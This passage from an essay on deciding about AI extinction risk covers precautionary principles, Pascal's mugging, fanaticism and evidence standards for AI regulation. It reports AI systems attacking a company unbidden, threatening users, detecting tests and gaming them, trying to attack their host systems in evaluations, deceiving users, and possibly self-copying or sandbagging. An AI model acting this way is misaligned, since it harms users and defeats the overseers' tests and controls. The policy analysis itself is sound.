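4. The threats under consideration are realistic, not merely imaginable.

Extinction clearly meets the third condition, and the fourth is at least arguable now that AI agents have carried out a large attack nobody ordered. The first is partly met, because people have estimated the risk but their estimates differ enormously. The second is the hardest to meet, because a cancer patient, for example, cares a great deal about what superintelligence might do for medicine. Gardiner's principle therefore gives little support to a permanent ban, but more to a delay of a few years, after which most people could still enjoy the benefits.

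Maximin also needs a choice whose worst outcome is bearable. If we never build superintelligence, an engineered pandemic could still wipe us out. Once extinction is the worst outcome of every choice, the rule produces a tie, and people have to go back to asking how likely each outcome is. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also supports precautions against the worst case, partly because politicians put off measures that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. That is a good reason to correct for their impatience, but it doesn't give a way to choose between two possible catastrophes.

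### What a delay loses for good

Sunstein himself makes the best objection to these principles, which is that every option may cause irreversible losses. Countries that burn less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which have lasting dangers of their own, and money spent on cutting emissions can't be spent again. Some economists have used irreversibility to argue for spending less on climate change while we learn more. We therefore can't decide whether to prevent an irreversible loss until we have compared it with the losses that preventing it might cause.

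Delaying AI could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, each year of delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths, which could not be undone. This is why Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI makes people live longer.

With about eight billion people alive, a 0.4% risk of extinction equals about 30 million expected deaths. On these assumptions, a year's delay saves as many lives as it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points. The required reduction would be smaller if we counted years of life, because most people who die of disease are old, and much smaller if we counted future generations. It would also be smaller if doctors could get many of the same cures from narrower AI systems.

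The deaths during a delay should count in full. But people who regret the delay can end it next year and have the cures from then on, whereas extinction leaves nobody to change course.

Rules that are meant to be reversible can last far longer than anyone intended. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, and no president ordered an end to the ban until 2025. In the worked example, a delay that never ended would be worth nothing, compared with 38 for going ahead. If the delay is certain to expose any danger, it is still the better choice unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above 57%. But if the delay has only a 30% chance of exposing the danger, that limit falls to about 18%. A law that expires unless legislators renew it would lower the risk of a permanent delay, though a later legislature could keep renewing it out of habit.

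A rival might launch the same technology while a cautious country waits. Suppose the rival is certain to do so and the danger would affect everyone. The cautious country might discover the danger but couldn't prevent it, so waiting would be worth 28.2, the same as if it had learned nothing. Going ahead would be better, at 38. If there is a 50% chance that the rival also holds back, waiting is worth 58.2 and is again the better choice.

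That calculation leaves out any harm from the rival's lead. A lead in AI could grow if AI speeds up its own development, although such leads don't always last. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for just four years. A government that used superintelligence to make its rule permanent would also have caused an existential catastrophe, so a rival's lead could cause a loss as large and permanent as the one the delay was meant to prevent. This is a serious objection to one country waiting alone, but it is much weaker if the country's rivals share the delay and can check it.

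## When a probability is too small to drive the decision

Multiplying a loss by its probability works well for floods and fires, because the damage they can do is limited. The method becomes unreliable when someone can make the imagined loss as large as they like, because that loss can then outweigh everything else, however small its probability.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is wise to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. Believers might gain an infinite reward, and any chance of that, however small, has a higher expected value than anything finite. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

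*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version without infinity. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly bigger than that.

The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the expected number of victims can still be enormous. On a common view, a claim becomes less probable as its shortest full description gets longer. Each extra arrow makes the threat only one character longer but increases the number of victims so much that the probability can't fall fast enough to compensate.

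In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay Pascal many times over tomorrow if he hands over his wallet. Pascal sensibly answers that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal to estimate the chance that he would keep *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days for the loss of one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

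Pascal's mistake was naming a probability before he heard the offer. To be safe from every offer, he would have to lower the probability at least in proportion as the offer grew. It is hard to see why a wizard who can grant 10¹⁹ days should be ten times less likely than one who can grant 10¹⁸.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post objects that paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths, which is Hansson's test of alternative effects. Another replies that people keep their word slightly more often than chance. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, that slight difference decides the matter. Anyone who maximises expected value without a limit on the stakes will therefore end up obeying whoever claims the highest stakes, even though such claims usually have the least evidence.

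### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles has an unwelcome consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10²¹, and its owner dies that night.

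Larger cuts require fewer swaps. If each swap cuts the probability by 1%, going from certainty to one in a million takes ln(0.000001)/ln(0.99), or about 1,375 swaps.

Every swap looked like a bargain, yet the result is terrible. There are only three ways to respond:

- **Accept fanaticism.** The last ticket really is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- **Refuse a swap.** At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. They call this timidity.
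- **Give up transitivity.** This is the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Without it, every swap can be an improvement although the last ticket is worse than the first.

Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that the ticket's owner could have had ten billion years with a probability above 99% by stopping after ten swaps. But the owner would then need a reason to refuse the eleventh swap, which offers ten times as many years at almost the same odds.

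Giving up transitivity creates a different problem. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay a small fee for each swap and another to return to the first ticket. They would then have the ticket they started with and less money, and could repeat the cycle.

The same problem arises if we replace years of happiness with years of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to defend in this case, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many.

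### Ignoring very small probabilities

The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019).

The size of a probability depends on how we divide up the risk. Suppose a factory ignores any risk below one in a million, and its smoke gives each of 100 million people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Every person's risk is below the threshold, but about ten people will die. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object that a threshold can lead us to ignore even the certain death of somebody. The factory could add the risks together first, but it would then have to decide which of its actions, and how many years, to include. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary people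 with limited information can't use a threshold that avoids ignoring certain deaths. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, acknowledge that the risk researchers Aven and Seif still think the idea is useful in practice.

A risk from AI can disappear in the same way. A 1% risk spread evenly over a century comes to about one in 520,000 a week. A company that reviewed its plans weekly and ignored any risk below one in 100,000 would never have to consider it.

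Ignoring every outcome with a tiny probability also fails because likely outcomes can be divided into many unlikely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and it would be absurd to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version that ignores only the best and worst extremes of what might happen. But then creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one with a probability just above it. Long shots just above the threshold would also be as attractive as before. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads back to fanatical choices or makes preferences circular.

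*In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, argues for ignoring sufficiently abnormal possibilities rather than sufficiently improbable ones. A particular ticket winning the lottery is improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win. Smith is replying to three objections in Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023). His rule might appeal to people who distrust every numerical estimate about AI, but they would have to agree on what counts as abnormal for a technology with no precedent.

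### Putting a limit on value

We could instead put a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing can be worth more than ten billion lives, for example, then a one-in-10-quadrillion chance is worth at most a millionth of a life, which is too little to justify paying the mugger.

Beckstead and Thomas show what this implies in less exotic cases. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the limit, and someone has to choose between two bets on a fair coin:

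| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | An hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | An hour and one second of misery |

Bet A ranks higher under the limit, even though bet B looks far better. The extra years add so little this close to the limit that the extra second of misery outweighs them.

If the limit applies to the whole world, the value of helping people here can also depend on how well life has gone in distant galaxies. If enough good things had happened there, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would hardly matter. A limit on badness has a similar effect, since after enough deaths, further deaths would hardly count. A very high limit avoids most of these results, but Kosonen notes that it can still lead people to favour gambles that seem fanatical.

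### Accepting the gamble

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that these alternatives are worse than fanaticism. Its main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future, by running minds on an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better even if the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

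Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. That is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a one-in-a-million chance is negligible, and equally any feeling that a gamble is worth taking.

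A stronger argument, which Kosonen sets out, doesn't assume that anyone should maximise expected value. Suppose we can save one person for certain or take a 40% chance of saving four. On a distant planet that we can't affect, there is a 40% chance that nobody will survive some disaster, and a 20% chance each of one, two or three survivors. Our gamble happens to succeed exactly when nobody survives there. The table gives the chance of each total across both planets (the numbers are illustrative):

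| Total saved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If we save one person for certain | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| If we gamble | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The gamble is better even for someone who hates risk, because it only moves 20 percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best. If events on a planet we can't affect shouldn't influence our choice, the gamble must also be better when we ignore that planet. The same reasoning applies to a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million and one people if the other planet has a million possible numbers of survivors. It also applies to probabilities as small as we like.

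But fanaticism has strange consequences too. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ happy lives if that takes n tosses. The expected prize is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, which is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. A fanatic would therefore swap any prize, however large, for another play of the game.

Kosonen shows how to exploit this. Suppose the fanatic holds a ticket for a slightly better game, with one extra life in every prize. Whatever she wins, she will later give up the prize and $100 for an ordinary ticket. She foresees this, so she pays $50 now to rule out the later swap, although she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing every offer. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, under a few modest assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite one, as in Pascal's original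 wager.

Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive. A government can't wait for philosophers to settle it, so it helps to know whether the decision about a particular risk depends on the answer.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in a real case, climate change. A probability distribution has a **fat tail** if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that we have too little data to know how widely the possible warming varies, and that this extra uncertainty makes the tail fat.

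He combined this with a standard assumption about wellbeing. When γ is 2, as in one of Jones's cases, the part of wellbeing that depends on consumption is −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's. It falls from −1 today to −10 if consumption drops to a tenth, and to −100 if it drops to a hundredth. Suppose, for illustration, that a drop to a tenth has a 1% chance, a drop to a hundredth a 0.1% chance, and so on. The first adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the expected loss, and the second adds 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. Each further step adds roughly another 0.1, so the total has no limit. Weitzman called the general result a "dismal theorem" because it implies that society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk.

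William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough. In the example, if each tenfold drop were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the contributions would shrink and the total would be finite. Wellbeing also has to fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. He added that people may be able to learn about a danger and respond before the worst happens.

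The condition about wellbeing is hard to believe, because people accept slightly more dangerous jobs for slightly higher pay. They wouldn't do that if death were infinitely bad. Weitzman knew that he could make the expected loss finite by capping the worst outcome, but its size then depends heavily on the cap.

If we count only people alive today, the loss from human extinction is finite. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The theorem therefore doesn't make the expected cost of AI risk infinite unless we also count future people and put no limit on how many there could be.

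### Whether the case for worrying about AI is Pascalian

AI as Normal Technology accuses some people who worry about extinction of reasoning like Pascal. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it would prevent every life that might ever follow, including simulated ones, then reducing the risk should always be everyone's top priority. The charge is fair against that version of the argument. The table gives the smallest reduction in the risk of extinction that would justify a $10 billion programme, at $10 million a life:

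| Whose lives count | Smallest reduction that justifies $10 billion |
|---|---|
| Americans alive today | About 1 in 340,000 |
| A trillion future people as well (illustrative) | About 1 in a billion |
| 10³⁰ future people as well (illustrative) | About 1 in 10²⁷ |

Nobody could ever have evidence that a programme fails the last test, so it would justify almost any programme.

But people can worry about AI without counting any future lives. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about 38 trillion times the probability Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. That usage would also cover the case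 for preparing a city for a major earthquake.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications for policy, but they object that nobody has shown the risk to be 1%, and that it might be 0.01% or far less. That is a serious possibility, since changing the format of the question lowered the public's estimate more than a millionfold.

The 1% estimate still matters even if someone doubts it, because the expected harm depends on the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each is to be right. That average falls to around one in a million only if the doubter gives the 1% estimate no more than about one chance in 10,000 of being right.

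A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Pascal's mugger argues the same way. In Bostrom's story, the mugger reminds Pascal that everyone is fallible, and anyone can invent a 1% risk and ask us to allow some chance that it is correct. We therefore need a reason to give the figure any weight. For AI we have several: companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI agents have already attacked a company without orders, and even most of the superforecasters put the risk well above one in a million. These reasons don't show that the risk is 1% rather than 0.01%. A government should spend far less if the risk is 0.01%, but that would still mean 800,000 expected deaths, so the government should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend.

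We can test whether an argument is Pascalian by asking what budget its supporters would recommend if the probability were a thousand times lower. Supporters who treat the danger like any other would recommend a smaller budget or none, while those who reason like Pascal's mugger would recommend the same budget and justify it by pointing to even more future people.

### The chance that one effort makes the difference

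An effort to prevent a catastrophe may have only a tiny chance of succeeding, even if the catastrophe is fairly likely. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% (illustrative figures). If they all contribute equally, each of them reduces it by one in ten million. That still saves 800 lives on average, but someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would quit. If all 10,000 did the same, the risk would return to 1%, and expected deaths would rise by eight million.

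The factory example had the same problem. It makes more sense to judge the whole effort first and then ask what one more person would add. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a working paper in which Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities can still have reason to care about the distant future.

The chance that a seat belt saves someone's life on a particular journey is tiny, but a driver makes thousands of journeys and fastening the belt takes two seconds. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit. A researcher's career is a much bigger sacrifice than fastening a belt, so the case for it depends on whether the whole field achieves anything close to that 0.1 percentage points.

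Nobody knows whether it does, and a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why this is hard to estimate. With an asteroid, we can work out the risk if nobody intervenes, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. A forecast of extinction already includes some guess about that work, so we can't tell from it how much an extra project would help.

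A measure might even increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably do so. Another reader objects that if forecasts of the risk are too unreliable to use, it is hard to be confident in their forecast about restrictions. The objection applies equally to people who are sure restrictions would help.

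## What standard of evidence a public decision needs

Someone who has weighed this evidence might conclude that the risk from superintelligence is 3% and give a tenth of her salary to safety research without having to explain herself to anyone. A minister who stops a company from training a new model because of the same estimate owes an explanation, since the company never agreed to bear the loss.

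### Giving reasons to the people who pay

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government acting on a forecast has to explain it to the public, which it can do only if the forecaster has explained it to the government. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race needn't explain them, since readers can ignore them. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle, usually called public justification, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasons matter most when a measure imposes large burdens and some people bear much more than others. For instance, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would burden the people and companies that stand to benefit from open models.

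Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict AI. These people must justify their probability estimates and address the concern that they are too high, while their opponents don't have to show that the estimates aren't too low. This rule covers who has to justify a law and doesn't settle what anyone should believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that do some good on balance even if the risk is negligible. The reader who doubted their confidence that restrictions would increase the risk agreed, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also do good if the risk is high. That is a fair amendment. A town that used only the first test would never build a flood barrier, because a barrier is useless if floods never come.

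The principle of public justification applies to more than restrictions. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes millions of people to a risk they never accepted, so it seems to owe them a reason too. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of a ban is certain, while the danger is speculative. That is a good reason to demand strong evidence for a ban, but not to let developers offer no evidence of safety.

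In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe, and argues that the evidence should be stronger when a failure would be worse or harder to reverse. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Navaie uses this only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics. He also concedes that no finite set of tests could show that a general-purpose system is completely safe. A law that required such proof would therefore effectively ban these systems.

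### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide before all the evidence is in. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

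Early rules can become entrenched, as the American ban on supersonic flight did. But waiting helps only if the evidence improves. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. A government that waited two years might know less about the newest models at that time than it knows about today's.

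### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI models. He said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote that risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to wait until they understood the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

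Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a government that insists on evidence before acting may never get it. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it broke up on its tenth launch.

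To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that every packet must list its ingredients concerns process. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules straight away, because these reduce the ignorance. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted 14 at least in part, and the United States had adopted one.

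Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco debate of 1965, when a cancer doctor urged Congress to do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that people can use a demand for evidence as an excuse. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, and nobody has evidence of that quality about superintelligence. Casper and colleagues add that the article by the 17 researchers didn't disclose that five of them had ties to technology companies. That is a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but it doesn't make its argument wrong.

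The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors demanded a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policies, and requiring a registration form isn't highly committal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also takes a middle position. It counts any systematic analysis as evidence, because AI has no equivalent of medicine's controlled trials, and it recommends policies that generate more evidence. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped to write the *International AI Safety Report*, so they can evidently agree on how to describe the evidence.

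People still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the disadvantages of registration practically negligible. A company might object that registration is a first step toward licensing. They reply that the information would lead to stricter rules only if it persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. This reply is convincing for paperwork but less so for outside testing, because testers may need access to unreleased models, which are targets for theft.

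### A standard that rises with the burden

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecast needs less justification when the measure is less drastic, such as preparing for economic disruption. The expected cost of a catastrophe shows how much less. A measure is worth adopting when the probability of the catastrophe is above

cost of the measure / (share of catastrophes it would prevent × size of the loss)

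Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000, that a reporting law would cost 1 and prevent one catastrophe in twenty, and that a halt to AI development would cost 400 and prevent four in five. The law is then worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1/(0.05 × 10,000), or 0.2%, and the halt is worthwhile if it is above 400/(0.8 × 10,000), or 5%. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and the AI experts' 3% both fall between these thresholds, so a parliament could pass the reporting law and reject the halt without deciding which group to believe.

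| Measure | Evidence that would suffice | Value if the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and outside testing | A plausible way for serious harm to happen, and signs that outsiders couldn't see it coming | Good: the same reports expose fraud, security flaws and ordinary faults |
| Preparedness | A realistic emergency that the government couldn't handle today | Fairly good, if the same staff and legal powers help in other emergencies |
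| Conditional commitments | Agreement that a certain ability would be dangerous without certain safeguards, and a way to test for it | Fair: testing costs something, but the expensive safeguards wait for the trigger |
| A general halt | Independently checked evidence that the risk is large, that safeguards can't contain it, and that a halt would reduce it | Poor: people lose the benefits and gain little safety |

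Halting a single training run requires much less evidence, because the company has to judge only one system and loses only a few weeks or months of progress on it.

Preparing for a crisis doesn't require an estimate of its probability, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Britain ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but its plans didn't anticipate a disease like Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The paper suggests starting from what a government would have to do in a crisis. For example, a government could ask who would notice if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would be responsible, and whether that agency would have the legal power to shut the computers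 down.

In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against a range of AI emergencies, then ranked them under several decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that help in many futures without backfiring, and another was based only on the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, containing a system already in use ranked first. If the pattern holds, a government can start preparing before its members agree on how large the risk is. But no more than two people rated each capability, and the ranking depends on which emergencies the planners imagine. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed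 the resulting list.

In a **conditional commitment**, a developer names a dangerous ability in advance and states what it will do if a model has it. METR proposed in 2023 that AI companies make such commitments, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve policies of this kind. Someone who expects the ability in 2028 and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the sceptic expects never to have to carry it out.

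They can still disagree about whether a model has crossed the line. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' thresholds differ considerably and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm when a model reaches one. Companies also choose which abilities to track. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI listed a model's ability to undermine safeguards, copy itself without help and deliberately underperform in tests for further research, partly because it was still working out how to test for them. Those three abilities are major concerns for people worried about losing control of a superintelligence, so by requiring risks to be measurable, OpenAI may fail to track the most dangerous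 ones.

BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". No company has yet had to observe this condition. It puts the burden of showing safety on the developer, but it has little force until somebody defines "safely".

### Who had to prove what in 2026

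Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI hadn't established that its new model, Astra, was at that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says only that the company "cannot rule out" the possibility. OpenAI still tightened its controls and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

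The precautions took substantial computing and time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the wider monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment". It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that further tests had put Astra at the Critical level after all. If the company had waited for that result before taking precautions, it would have worked on the model for more than three weeks under weaker controls. One confirmed suspicion doesn't show how often such suspicions are false, but a company can tolerate several false alarms that each delay it by a few weeks.

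Under a "cannot rule out" standard, the developer must show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but the developer also judges whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI based part of its case for releasing Astra on tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. That is an improvement, but a clean record in, say, 100 tests would still be compatible with misbehaviour 3% of the time, and Astra might behave better when it recognises a test.

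OpenAI has since moved towards a more demanding standard, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long had to write them. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure this would be enough, but thought a full version would be far better than current practice. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

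With a safety case, the developer has to stop if it can't produce a good argument that the model is safe, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. But somebody independent needs to look for flaws in the argument, as Kent did with the collider physicists' argument. AI researchers seldom arrange this. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an outside check of its main claim, although ten papers are too few to give a precise rate.

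OpenAI applied a similar standard when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and was more likely to act without permission, but nobody had to prove that it would harm anyone. thezvi reports that Sam Altman called the decision a normal part of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Cancelling the release was both cautious and in OpenAI's commercial interest, so the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if the two conflicted.

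Anthropic reversed the burden of proof in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had required Anthropic to stop unless it could show that its safeguards were good enough, whereas now anyone who wants it to stop has to persuade it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that competition usually defeats voluntary restraint when nobody verifies or enforces it. A company may also have an honest reason to abandon such a pledge, since pausing alone could let a less careful rival take the lead. Whatever the reason, the public can't rely on a promise that the company is free to withdraw.

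Some companies now say they want binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) commits OpenAI to seeking mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Common standards would stop each company from choosing a threshold that suits it. But if the companies write the standards, they would be deciding how much evidence the public can demand from them, so a government should have independent experts check the standards.

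### Recording the decision

A government that acts on incomplete evidence should write down its reasons in a form that someone can check later. Suppose officials require outside testing of the most powerful models. Their record might look like this (all the entries are illustrative):

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | By the end of 2031, an AI system acting against its operators' wishes will kill at least 1,000 people |
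| Range of probabilities | 1% to 8%, with the source and reasoning for each figure |
| Decision | Outsiders must test the most powerful models before release; worthwhile if the probability is above 0.5% |
| Short-term prediction | 40% chance that testers find a dangerous ability in the first year that the developer had missed |
| Trigger for revision | Tighten the rule if this happens with two models; relax it if testers find nothing new in 20 models in a row |
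| Review date | 1 March 2028, or within 30 days of a trigger |

Readers can see from the range whether the decision depends on who is right. Here even the lowest estimate is above 0.5%, so the officials don't have to decide whether 1% or 8% is right. If the range had run from 0.1% to 8%, they would have had to explain why they gave weight to the higher figures.

The record includes a short-term prediction because the main claim will be hard to judge by 2028. If the probability over five years is 8%, the first year has about a 98% chance of passing without such a disaster, so a quiet year would hardly be evidence that the officials were wrong. A reviewer will learn much more from the testers' results. Officials who keep many records like this can also score their predictions to find out whether they tend to exaggerate.

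Each trigger should be observable, and the record should name who must act on it, so that nobody overlooks it the way OpenAI overlooked some of the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.
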